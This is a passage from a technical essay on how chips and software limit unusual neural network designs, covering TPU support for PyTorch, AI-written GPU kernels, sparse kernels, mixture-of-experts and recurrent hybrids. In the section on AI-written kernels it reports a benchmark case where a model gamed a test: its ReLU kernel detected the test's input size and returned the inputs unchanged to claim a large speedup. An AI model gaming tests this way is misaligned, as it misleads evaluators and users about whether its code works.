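In PyTorch, 81.4% of the functions that ran on both the GPU and the TPU were more than 10 times slower on the TPU. In JAX, 91.8% were faster on the TPU, because JAX used XLA, the compiler for TPUs, from the beginning, while PyTorch got its TPU support later through a separate library. Even among PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46% failed on the TPU. Newer hardware didn't help much either, as failure rates on the A100, a much more powerful GPU, were within about a percentage point of those on the T4. Functions most often failed because nobody had written a kernel for the operation on that chip.

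These results need some discounting because the slowdowns come from short tests, and a TPU spends time compiling a program before the first run. PyTorch's sorting function took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long, and compilation or data transfer probably explains most of the difference. In a training run that lasts for days, these delays occur only once or are hidden, as Mince and colleagues acknowledge. Some failures also involved features that exist only for GPUs, such as a setting that speeds up copying from a computer's main memory to the card. It is fair to count these as failures because a programmer has to rewrite the code, but they are weak evidence of whether a TPU can do the arithmetic.

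The tests used PyTorch 1.12, TensorFlow 2.11 and JAX 0.4.8, and the results describe 2023. They show convincingly that the choice of framework largely determined the choice of chip that year.

### What CUDA is and why users stay

For PyTorch users, that chip was NVIDIA's. By then, CUDA had grown from a programming language into a set of tools, including cuDNN and cuBLAS. CUDA programs run only on NVIDIA chips.

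Writing a fast CUDA kernel is hard. A kernel runs as many threads at once, and Nair and Jiang describe the decisions a programmer must make even for a plain matrix multiplication. The GPU has three levels of memory, each smaller and faster than the one before, so the programmer cuts the matrices into tiles that fit the fast levels. Tiles that are too large or too small slow the program down. Speed also depends on the order of the loops and on how many repetitions of a loop are written out in full. Choices that work well for one matrix size or chip may work badly for another. NVIDIA's engineers have made these decisions for the common operations, but cuDNN's code is closed, so a rival cannot simply adapt it.

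The frameworks reinforce this advantage. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位*, a Chinese news report, writes that NVIDIA GPUs were already the standard research hardware when Meta developed PyTorch in 2016, so many PyTorch features were designed for them. By one estimate in the report, 85% of AI applications use PyTorch.

Researchers then design models for the chips they have. *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026), a talk by the engineers who lead PyTorch's current TPU project, gives examples in its slides. Many transformers split their attention vectors into pieces of 64 numbers, for instance, but a TPU would work better with 128 or 256. Such a model runs slower than it could on a TPU even if every kernel it needs exists. A team that leaves NVIDIA has to replace kernels, tools and sometimes parts of the model, as the developers of SpikingBrain, a brain-inspired language model,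 found when they moved to a cluster of non-NVIDIA chips.

### Compilers and PyTorch on TPUs

Since 2023 software engineers have tried to solve this problem by making kernels easier to write and by removing the need to write them. Triton, a language inside Python, lets a programmer describe the work tile by tile while the compiler handles much of the memory management and the division into threads. PyTorch's torch.compile records a model's operations as a graph, merges neighboring operations and generates Triton kernels for the merged steps. In principle this provides what capsule routing lacked in 2018, because the merged kernel no longer writes intermediate results to main memory.

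Google has a similar aim for TPUs. Its first attempt, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020 and is the kind of software that did badly in the 2023 test. According to Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, programmers had to mark by hand which code to compile, compilation was very slow, and PyTorch's usual mode, which runs each line immediately, was not available. In mid-2025 Google and Meta started over with TorchTPU, which they released as open source in October 2026. The goal is for a program to run after changing only the word "cuda" to "tpu", though reaching peak speed would take further changes.

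TorchTPU covers about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations. Simpson reports that the team checked the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and that they run without changes. Earlier in the year, van Greunen and colleagues tested 4,315 models, and 68.8% ran. Another 289 failed because they needed missing operations, but only 14 different operations were missing. A few gaps can therefore block many models, and engineers who know which gaps matter can close them quickly.

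The slides also show how much merging operations helps. On one TPU, a training step for Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, took 0.64 seconds with operations running one at a time, 0.29 seconds when TorchTPU merged them automatically, and 0.047 seconds after full compilation. This speedup of almost 14 times came entirely from software. For a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, full compilation made training 2.4 times faster.

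Large models now run well. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese technology report, Google measured up to 52% of peak FLOP/s when training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model. That is a hardware penalty of about 1.9. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimates that at 100 tokens per second per user, Google's Ironwood TPU produces a million tokens for $0.181, about 19% less than NVIDIA's B200.

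For ordinary transformers, then, PyTorch no longer ties a user to NVIDIA as firmly as it did in 2023. The effect on unusual methods is less clear, because Mince and colleagues sampled functions from every level of popularity, while the TorchTPU team chose frequently downloaded models. A model that nobody downloads because its operations are slow would not appear in the TorchTPU test. TorchTPU does let researchers start on an unusual operation by writing their own kernel, in Google's Pallas language or in Helion, which also works on GPUs.

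### AI systems that write kernels

AI systems now write GPU kernels, which could help unusual operations more than any compiler does. The standard test is KernelBench, in which a language model tries to write faster CUDA versions of 250 PyTorch programs. Of these, 100 are single operations, 100 are chains of operations, and 50 are complete networks. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) lists several later tests and two models trained specifically for this work, Kevin and KernelLLM.

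High scores came quickly. *LLM4LLM* (2026), for instance, lists two systems that beat PyTorch on 98% and 100% of the chain problems on an A100. But *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Stanford, found two flaws in the original test. First, PyTorch by default multiplied matrices of 4-byte numbers on the GPU's general-purpose cores, although one setting sends them to the much faster Tensor Cores with a negligible loss of accuracy. A generated kernel could therefore look fast just by using the Tensor Cores. In 2005 and 2006, comparisons with untuned code had similarly exaggerated the advantage of GPUs.

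The second flaw was that all the test inputs were positive, and some models exploited this. One problem was to implement ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected inputs of the test's size and returned them unchanged, which is correct when nothing is negative. The kernel scored a 374-fold speedup.

Zhang and colleagues fixed both flaws and tested seven models, taking the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. With the fixes, the average speed of kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's to 0.88 times. Its kernels were correct for 98.4% of the problems, and about half of them ran faster than PyTorch. Most of the wins came on operations that mainly move data, where merging steps into one kernel reduces main memory accesses. The losses were concentrated in large matrix multiplications, which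 NVIDIA's engineers have been tuning for years.

That average is probably too pessimistic as a guide to what AI can do. In the tests, which Zhang and colleagues ran in May 2026, each model wrote its kernel in one attempt, without running it or measuring its speed. A human programmer would do both. With 2-byte numbers, for which PyTorch already uses the Tensor Cores, GPT-5.5's kernels for the chain problems ran 1.63 times faster than PyTorch. *AlphaLab* (2026) gave AI agents up to 50 experiments per campaign and compared their kernels with torch.compile, which is harder to beat than plain PyTorch. The average speedups were 5.17 times for GPT-5.2 and 4.63 times for Claude Opus, but they cover only the 54 tasks that both models solved, and a few very large speedups can dominate a mean. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), which trained a model to write Triton kernels, found that gains generally shrink against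 torch.compile because the compiler has already made the easy improvements.

### What a missing kernel costs now

The KernelBench problems are common operations, so AI-written kernels are usually compared with ones that experts have tuned. An unusual operation has no tuned kernel and starts as a chain of standard kernels with copying in between, like the capsule layer. Merged kernels gain the most over chains like this. An AI system that loses to cuBLAS on matrix multiplication could therefore still give a capsule researcher most of the available speed. This is an inference from which tests AI systems won and lost, since none of them contains a truly new operation.

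Some of the old difficulties remain. The KernelBench-Verified tests cover only running a network, but researchers mostly need to train one, and generated kernels failed on the backward pass in 2018. The same paper notes that torch.compile fails on programs whose steps depend on the data or that define their own backward pass. Brain-like methods often have one or both features. As the ReLU case shows, researchers also have to check that a generated kernel computes the right thing, although a slow version in plain PyTorch makes a good reference.

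Expert work on a single operation can still make it much faster. FlashAttention, a hand-written kernel for the attention block, runs 2 to 4 times faster than the standard version. Many engineers do this kind of work for transformers, but few or none do it for a new method, so a reasonable guess is that unusual operations still run 2 to 4 times slower than they could with better software. In 2019 the slowdown was closer to 8 times, or the researcher had to accept a hundred times too much copying. A slowdown of 2 to 4 times can still discourage a student with one GPU, but it is too small to cancel the advantage of a method that needs a hundred times fewer operations.

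Better software cannot raise the limits set by the chip. The capsule layer could gain so much from it because the layer's data never needed to leave the chip. A method that gives every example in a batch its own weight matrix is limited to about 1 FLOP per byte read from memory with 2-byte weights, whether a person, a compiler or an AI system writes the kernel. Kernels for sparse matrices face a similar limit.

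## Sparse networks on chips made for dense arithmetic

Better software can help sparse networks less than it can help capsule networks, because the non-zero numbers in a sparse network can be anywhere and the chip has to look up where each one is.

### How sparse the brain is

Subutai Ahmad is chief technology officer of Numenta, a company that applies neuroscience to AI. In the Microsoft Research podcast episode *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, he estimates that about 1% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment and about 1% of the possible connections between neurons exist, so roughly 1 in 10,000 possible connections is in use. He says the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, runs about 70 trillion connections on 12 watts, while GPUs would need something like a megawatt for a model with as many weights. Treating a connection as a weight is a loose analogy, but the difference in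 power is so large that it would remain even if the comparison were off by a good deal.

Zeros should save work because multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum. Multiplying a matrix with M rows and K columns by a batch of N vectors takes M × K × N multiplications. If 1% of the weights are non-zero, only 1% of those multiplications are needed. If only 1% of the inputs are non-zero as well, the work falls by another factor of 100.

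### Storing and finding the non-zeros

In a dense matrix, an entry's place in memory gives its row and column, but for a sparse matrix the program has to store positions too. The simplest format stores the value, row and column of each non-zero entry, so a matrix with 90% zeros takes 30% as many numbers as the dense version. *Beyond Masked Sparsity* (Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu, 2026) uses this format. The common compressed-row format stores the entries row by row, so each non-zero needs only a value and a column, plus a short list of where each row begins.

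Suppose a row of weights is 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 3. The program stores the values 7 and 3 and their column numbers, 3 and 6. To compute the output, the chip reads the column number 3, fetches the third input and multiplies it by 7. It then reads the column number 6, fetches the sixth input, multiplies it by 3 and adds the two products.

With a batch, the chip fetches the same entry from every vector at once, so it still reuses each weight. But the positions of those entries jump around from one weight to the next, as Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AscSpMM*. The chip can't load one contiguous block of inputs and work through it, and its fast on-chip memory often lacks the inputs for the next weight. Rows also differ in length, so some processors have to wait for others.

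Tensor Cores widen the gap because they need full rectangular tiles of numbers, so scattered weights usually go to the general-purpose cores. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, puts the H100's speed at about 989 trillion FLOP/s on its Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion on everything else. Even a sparse kernel that kept every general-purpose core busy would run at about one sixteenth of the dense speed.

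### When skipping zeros pays off

A sparse kernel finishes before a dense one if

share of non-zero entries < sparse speed / dense speed

where the sparse speed counts only operations on non-zero entries. If the sparse kernel runs at one twentieth of the dense speed, it wins only when more than 95% of the entries are zero.

The best kernels of 2026 come close to that example. Liu, Pu and Zhang (2026), in *AsyncSparse*, timed several on an H100 with 414 matrices, mostly from science and engineering, and batches of up to 1,024 vectors. On matrices with at least 1% non-zero entries, their fastest kernel averaged 23.5 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA's own sparse library, cuSPARSE, averaged 5.0 trillion. The H100's dense peak in the same number format is about 495 trillion, so the two kernels ran at about 1/21 and 1/99 of it. They would break even at roughly 95% and 99% zeros. (Dense kernels usually reach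 only 80–85% of the peak, which lowers both thresholds slightly.)

Direct comparisons with dense multiplication gave similar results. Li and colleagues ran 48 tests on an A100, using matrices with 90% to 99.9% zeros. cuSPARSE beat the dense kernel in only 8 of them and took about 2.6 times as long on average. Sputnik, a kernel written for sparse neural networks, was 1.62 times faster than dense. The tests favored the sparse kernels because the non-zeros came in vertical runs of 16, which suit the hardware. On OpenAI's sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that kernels for the general-purpose cores were faster than dense multiplication only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

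Small batches are an exception. With few vectors, the dense kernel also spends most of its time waiting for memory, so it is easier for a sparse kernel to beat. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an H100 kernel for batches of 16 or 32 vectors that beats dense multiplication with only 50–70% zeros, the first to do so on such chips. For a single vector and 95% zeros, Badour and colleagues wrote a kernel that ran 3.5 times faster than dense multiplication on a consumer card, while cuSPARSE took almost 9 times as long as dense. These gains matter more to someone running a model alone on one computer than to a company that serves many users and can fill large batches.

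### Pruning and sparse training

Neural networks can work without many of their weights. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues described pruning, which deletes the least useful weights of a trained network. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues removed about 89% of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy. But on a GPU with large batches, 89% zeros is still too few for sparse arithmetic to run faster than dense arithmetic. Pruning therefore reduced storage more reliably than running time.

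Sparse training goes further and keeps most weights at zero from early on. Methods such as SET and RigL drop weak connections during training and grow new ones elsewhere. The brain does something similar. Ahmad cites a study of adult mice in which about 30% of the connections in one area disappeared within four days and new ones took their place.

On a GPU, however, most of these methods only simulate sparsity. According to Badour and colleagues, these methods keep the full dense matrix and multiply it by a mask of zeros and ones, so the chip does all the original work plus the masking. In their single-vector test, the masked version took twice as long as an ordinary dense one.

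Training creates problems that a fast kernel for the forward pass doesn't solve. Backpropagation multiplies two dense matrices to compute a gradient for every weight, including those that are zero. Gao and colleagues expect this step to take the most compute at large scale. The standard optimizer keeps running averages for every weight, and they found that discarding most of these averages hurt training. Their models also learned better when they started dense and became sparse gradually, so sparsity saved nothing early in training.

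Badour and colleagues avoid the first problem by computing changes only for connections that exist. A single layer with 90% zeros trained 3.7 times faster than a dense one when batches were small. But a method that chooses new connections by how much they would reduce the error still has to compute the full table occasionally.

The OpenAI experiments also provide the best evidence that the poor fit between sparse networks and GPUs wastes a potential advantage. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code, the sparsest with about 1 in 1,000 weights non-zero. When they kept the number of non-zero weights fixed and spread them over a larger matrix, the models became more capable. So, at least at this scale, a sparser network can do more with the same number of useful operations. A GPU that treats the matrix as dense also multiplies by all the zeros, which cancels the benefit.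 Making a matrix of fixed size sparser, however, made the models less capable. The researchers call their models extremely inefficient to train and think they are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

### Zeros in regular patterns

To avoid scattered zeros, a designer can force them into a pattern. The mildest pattern is 2-in-4, which keeps two non-zero numbers in each group of four (*RT-Lynx*, 2026). Storing the position of each non-zero number within its group takes only 2 bits, and every group requires the same amount of work. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores have supported this pattern since the A100, with a theoretical speedup of 2 times.

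The measured speedups vary widely. *SlideSparse* (2026) covers large square matrices on NVIDIA chips, and *Mind the Approximation* (2026) covers a transformer for images. *Execution-Centric Characterization of FP8 Matrix Cores, Asynchronous Execution, and Structured Sparsity* (2026) covers an AMD chip with similar support for structured sparsity.

| Chip | Test | Speed with 2-in-4 zeros, relative to dense |
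|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Large square matrices | 2.08 |
| B200 | Large square matrices | 1.85 |
| H100 | Large square matrices | 1.73 |
| A100 | Image transformer | 0.8 |
| H100 | Image transformer | 0.5 |
| AMD MI300A | Square matrices | About 1 |
| AMD MI300A | Some rectangular matrices | 1.6–1.76 |

The same H100 speeds up by 73% in one test and slows to half speed in another, so the hardware feature alone doesn't guarantee a speedup. Matrix size explains much of the difference, because handling the positions takes a larger share of the time on small matrices. On AMD chips, *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) attributes the loss to the supply of data, since the sparse kernel kept the matrix units busy only 46% as often as the dense one did. At best, 2-in-4 sparsity is limited to 50% zeros and a gain of about 2x, while brain-like sparsity could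 bring a gain of 100x or more.

Larger patterns allow more zeros. In block sparsity, the program deletes whole squares of weights, for example 64 by 64, and stores one position for each square that remains. Each remaining square is a small dense multiplication, which Tensor Cores do well. The Stanford group that repeated Google's cat experiment used much the same method in 2013. Liu and colleagues deleted 90% of the blocks in the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, and also skipped parts of its attention. The model then processed a prompt of 64,000 tokens 2.66 times faster. They deleted blocks at random and ignored accuracy, so this speedup is an upper limit and the resulting model isn't usable.

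Software also affects whether sparsity makes a layer faster. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) tested a layer that kept 5% of its weights, arranged in blocks. PyTorch's own block kernel was slower than dense multiplication at every block size tested, while a custom kernel was faster.

The most regular option is to delete entire rows and columns, which leaves a smaller dense matrix that needs no special kernel. With this approach, *EcoSpa* (2025) reports 21% faster training and 50% less memory for a language model with a billion weights. But deleting a whole block or row also deletes any useful weights inside it. *HASTE* (2026) notes that the patterns GPUs support tend to be either rigid or limited to moderate sparsity.

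Skipping blocks works better where the zeros already cluster. *BLASST* (2025) describes a program that skips blocks of the attention table whose scores are too small to matter. Skipping about 70% of the table made reading a prompt 1.52 times faster. With 50% skipped, the model roughly matched the original on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

### Silent units in language models

Transformers can also have sparse activity, with most units in the feed-forward blocks inactive for any given token. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) at Sakana AI and NVIDIA encouraged this by adding a small penalty for activity during training. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in each block stayed active on average, and accuracy barely changed. They also wrote kernels that store only the active units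 and skip the rest.

If a chip could skip all the work for silent units, its speed would be its dense speed divided by the share of units that are active, according to *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026). At these activity levels, the feed-forward blocks would run almost 200 times faster. In practice, the group's largest model, with 2 billion weights, processed input text 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster.

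Much of the shortfall comes from the transformer's design. A modern feed-forward block has three weight matrices of equal size, and one of them, the gate, determines which units are active. The chip has to multiply by the whole gate before it can skip the inactive units in the other two matrices. Attention also stays dense. Cetin and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks account for over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models. At 80%, about 47% of the work would remain even if the other two matrices took no compute, which would limit the speedup to about 2.1 times.

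*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) describes a gate with far fewer weights, which removes part of the limit on speedups from sparsity. With 90% of the units silent, feed-forward blocks ran 2.06 times faster on a GPU with the standard gate and 3.31 times faster with the smaller one. The CPU was no better at using the zeros, with speedups of 1.53 and 1.88 times.

Batching speeds up dense layers but reduces the savings from inactive units. Each token activates a different set of units, and the chip has to load the weights for every unit that any token in the batch activates. If each token independently activates a random 1% of the units, a batch of 100 tokens needs the weights for about 63% of all units. Tokens from the same text overlap more than this, so the share is lower in practice, but it still grows with the batch size.

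### Chips that skip zeros

Scattered zeros slow other chips less. Numenta reported in 2021 that its sparse networks ran up to 100 times faster than dense ones on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure for one task. Its method combines several sparse tables, whose non-zeros are in different positions, into one dense table. The chip then does dense arithmetic on that table and uses purpose-built circuits to sort the results.

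Cerebras, a chip company, makes a processor whose cores each have their own memory beside the arithmetic units and start a multiplication only when a non-zero number arrives. In 2024 researchers from Cerebras and the software company Neural Magic trained versions of the language model Llama 2 7B with up to 70% of the weights at zero. Skipping every multiplication by zero would in theory make a model with 70% zeros 3.3 times faster. The researchers reported that training on the Cerebras chip came close to that speedup, and that running the model was up to 3 times faster on CPUs and 1.7 times faster on GPUs. Both companies had a commercial interest in these results, but the ranking of the chips fits their designs.

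Gao and colleagues doubt that a better chip can remove the penalty entirely. To use scattered weights, a chip needs wiring that can bring any number to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that a systolic array would fill with multipliers. They conclude that sparse models can never match dense ones in operations per second. That is probably right, but sparse models don't need to match that rate if they skip enough operations.

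### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, the kind of sparsity that spread through large language models, still use dense multiplication. They replace each large feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest, and the chip skips the rest. Each expert is an ordinary dense matrix, which is why Gao and colleagues call these models "weight-dense".

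DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights (5.5%) for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses 32 billion of its about 1 trillion weights (3.2%).

The chip runs these models efficiently by batching the tokens that go to the same expert, but filling the batches takes many tokens. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so an expert sees about 1 token in 32. An H100 needs 298 vectors per expert to reach its peak, so the system has to collect about 9,500 tokens. A large training run or a busy service can do this easily, but a single user cannot.

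The compromise comes surprisingly close to the brain in how much of the network is used at once. By Ahmad's figures, about 1% of the brain's connections are in use at any moment, because about 1% of neurons are active. The two models use about 3% to 6% of their weights. They keep the brain's main efficiency advantage, which is that a network can store far more than it uses for any one input.

Mixture-of-experts models don't reproduce the brain's sparse connectivity. Inside an expert, every input connects to every unit, and the chip computes every unit even when it contributes nothing. The router also chooses among a few hundred fixed groups of units, while the brain can activate almost any combination of neurons. Training adjusts the strength of an expert's connections but doesn't add or remove any. A mixture-of-experts model therefore can't test the idea that intelligence depends on fine-grained,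 changing connections, however well it runs.

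## Recurrent networks redesigned to run in parallel

Recurrent networks and sparse networks fit accelerators badly for different reasons. A recurrent network's weight matrices can be fully dense, but it processes text one token at a time, so the chip rarely has enough vectors to multiply at once. Researchers solved much of this problem by changing the mathematics of the recurrence rather than the chip. Recurrent layers have since replaced about three quarters of the attention layers in some of the largest language models.

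### Why each step waited for the last one

Before the transformer, the best language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler design from 2014. Both update a state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, at every token. The GRU's update is

h_t = (1 − z_t) × h_(t−1) + z_t × c_t

Here h_(t−1) is the old state and c_t is a candidate to replace it. For each number in the state, the gate z_t has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that number to replace. The network computes both z_t and c_t from the current token and the old state, so it can't start token 500 until it finishes token 499.

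A chip running a step-by-step network can still process separate texts in parallel, but rarely enough of them to reach peak speed. For *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained models with 7 billion weights on 8 texts of 2,048 tokens per GPU. With that batch, a transformer multiplies 16,384 vectors by each weight matrix at once, while a step-by-step network multiplies 8. An H100 needs 298 vectors to reach peak speed. If it fetches the weights from main memory at every step, 8 vectors allow at most 2.7% of that speed, a hardware penalty of about 37. Adding texts helps only until the memory is full, because backpropagation needs the states from every step of every text.

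El Zini, Rizk and Awad (2019), in *An Optimized and Energy-Efficient Parallel Implementation of Non-Iteratively Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, left the recurrent weights at random values and calculated only the output weights, in a single pass. They trained LSTMs on forecasting tasks up to 20 times faster than with parallel backpropagation, but the networks could not learn what to remember because their recurrent weights stayed fixed.

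The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not pass a state from one position to the next, so a chip can process every position at once during training. But the number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 16.8 million scores, and a text twice as long needs four times as many.

A transformer also has to store vectors for every earlier token as it generates text. Based on figures in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), standard attention in a model with 7 billion weights needs 537 megabytes per layer for a text of about 32,000 tokens, and a common compressed form needs 134 megabytes. One of the paper's recurrent layers needs 1.1 megabytes, regardless of the text's length.

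### A linear update and the parallel scan

The solution was to stop the gates from depending on the old state. If the network computes them from the current token alone, the update multiplies the old state by known numbers and adds known numbers:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the token's vector, A_t sets how much of the state to keep, and B_t sets how to write the token into the state. Researchers call a recurrent model with this linear update a state-space model.

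Write b_t for B_t x_t. The chip can calculate every A_t and b_t at the same time, because none of them depends on the state. Substituting step t − 1 into step t gives

h_t = A_t (A_(t−1) h_(t−2) + b_(t−1)) + b_t = (A_t A_(t−1)) h_(t−2) + (A_t b_(t−1) + b_t)

The two steps have merged into one step of the same form. The chip doesn't need h_(t−2) for the merge, so it can merge at every position at once:

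1. In round 1, each position merges its own step with the one before it and covers 2 steps.
2. In round 2, each position merges its result with the result from two positions back and covers 4 steps.
3. After k rounds, each position covers 2^k steps, so log2(L) rounds are enough to reach the start of a text of L tokens. The state there is zero, which leaves the added term as the answer.

If every A is 0.5 and the b values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the states computed step by step are 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125. The parallel method merges steps 1 and 2 into a multiplier of 0.25 and an added term of 2.5, and at the same time merges steps 3 and 4 into a multiplier of 0.25 and an added term of 5.5. The second round combines these to get the same final state, 0.25 × 2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125. The parallel method takes two rounds instead of four steps, and for a text of 4,096 tokens it takes 12 rounds instead of 4,096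 steps.

Computer scientists call this method a parallel scan, and Danieli and colleagues cite descriptions of it from 1986 and 1990. It doesn't work directly on an LSTM or GRU. Each step in those networks applies a nonlinear function to the state, so two steps can't be combined into one of the same form.

Linearity alone isn't enough, because each merge also multiplies two A matrices. For a state of 4,096 numbers, that takes about 69 billion multiplications if the matrices are full, but only 4,096 if they are diagonal (zero off the main diagonal). Designers therefore use diagonal or similarly simple matrices. With a diagonal matrix, each number in the state depends only on its own past and the input, and later blocks of the network mix the numbers.

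Merrill and colleagues cite a recurrent network with linear gates from 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. So the chips and the parallel scan were available by then, and the later delay probably had more to do with finding a linear design that handled language well.

### From S4 to Mamba-3

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) traces how designers simplified the matrix A. In S4 (2022), A was a structured matrix of complex numbers that stayed the same for every token, so the model couldn't keep or discard information based on a token's content. Mamba (2023) reduced A to a diagonal of real numbers and let the current token set them, which narrowed the gap with attention on language. Mamba-2 (2024) reduced A to a single number, α_t, that shrinks the whole state equally.

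This last simplification let the Tensor Cores do most of the work. Writing out the recurrence gives each output as a sum over the current and earlier tokens:

y_t = sum over s ≤ t of (α_(s+1) × … × α_t) × (C_t · B_s) × x_s

The vector C_t sets how the model reads its state. One dense matrix multiplication computes the products C_t · B_s for all pairs of tokens, much like the scores in attention. A full table of these products would also grow with the square of the text's length, so Mamba-2 splits the text into chunks, computes a table within each chunk and carries the state from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 262,144 products instead of 16.8 million.

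Fitting the chip this closely made the model weaker. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for faster and simpler training, and it performed worse than the first Mamba when both used the same amount of computation to run. Its multipliers are also always positive, so they can shrink a number in the state but never flip its sign. Parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones, needs such flips. A one-layer LSTM can solve it, but Mamba-2 did no better than chance. Mamba-3 lets pairs of numbers in the state rotate, which adds little computation, and it solved the task perfectly.

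Mamba-3 addresses a second misfit, which appears when a recurrent model generates text. Every text in a batch has its own state, so updating the states takes only about 2.5 FLOPs per byte of data moved, however large the batch is. An H100 needs about 295 to reach its peak, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused during this step. One version of Mamba-3 therefore feeds four input vectors into the state for each token instead of one. The chip moves about the same amount of data but does up to four times as much arithmetic on it. In a test on an H100 with a batch of 128, the update took 0.179 milliseconds instead of 0.156. Average accuracy on language tests rose by 1.2 points in models with 1.5 billion weights.

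At that size, the four-input version averaged 57.6% on these tests, compared with 55.4% for a transformer trained on the same 100 billion tokens. But the transformer was far better at finding facts in loosely structured documents. It scored 48.9% and 58.4% on two such tests, while the basic version of Mamba-3 scored 28.5% and 23.4%. Mamba-3 keeps what it has read in a fixed-size state, which can't hold every detail of a text, whereas a transformer can look back at all of it.

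The speed advantage also depends on prompt length. With a 512-token prompt, the basic Mamba-3 took about as long to read it and write a reply as Llama 3.2 1B, a small transformer. With a 16,384-token prompt, Mamba-3 was about 7 times faster. But when the models only had to read the prompt, the transformer was faster at every length tested.

### Hybrids in large language models

Lahoti and colleagues expect designers to use recurrent layers mainly in hybrids, which keep some attention layers for looking up information. Their hybrid, with one attention layer after every five Mamba-3 layers, scored 58.5% on the first of the two document tests, compared with 28.5% for Mamba-3 alone and 48.9% for the transformer.

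Several large hybrids use a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, or a variant of it. Its state is a table that links keys to values. For each token, the layer computes a key and a value, looks up the table's current value for that key, and adds a correction proportional to the difference between the two values. Gated DeltaNet fades old entries at one rate across the whole table, while Kimi Delta Attention, a variant from Moonshot AI, fades different parts of the table at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). The update is linear in the table, so the chip can still process it in parallel.

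Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI ran the closest large-scale comparison. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion weights, and replaced three of every four attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid had 7.0 billion weights and trained at about the same speed per token. It needed 49% fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 35% fewer to match its prediction error on web text.

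That is strong evidence for hybrids, with some limits. The layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced used a restricted kind of attention that covers only the last 4,096 tokens. After the main training stage, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code, at 17.1% compared with 19.6%. After a second stage, it did better than Olmo 3 in every group of standard tests, but the researchers had changed the data and batch size for that stage. On a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens (92.8% compared with 95.8%) but higher at 64,000 (76.9% compared with 70.9%).

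NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3 hybrids combine mixture-of-experts blocks with Mamba-2 layers and a few attention layers, because a Mamba-2 layer stores a constant amount of data as the model generates text, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). NVIDIA's reports on the three models, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), compare each model's speed in tokens per second with that of rival models. The Super and Ultra reports describe accuracy as comparable.

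| Hybrid | Total weights | Weights used per token | Speed relative to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 3 billion | 3.3 × Qwen3-30B, 2.2 × GPT-OSS-20B |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | Up to 7.5 × Qwen3.5-122B, 2.2 × GPT-OSS-120B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 5.9 × GLM-5.1, 4.8 × Kimi K2.6, 1.6 × Qwen3.5-397B |

These ratios don't measure how much of the speed comes from recurrence. Super and Ultra also use a compressed form of mixture-of-experts and predict several tokens at a time. NVIDIA also ran Ultra on its own serving software and the competing models on a different program. The Qwen3.5 models are also hybrids, with Gated DeltaNet layers, yet one was the slowest competitor in the Super test and another was the fastest competitor in the Ultra test.

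Moonshot has taken this approach furthest. *Kimi Linear*, a 2025 paper by its Kimi Team, reported that a hybrid with 48 billion weights beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Kimi Delta Attention replaces full attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Kimi, the Moonshot brand that released the model, reports that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, but that figure also includes the effects of several other changes.

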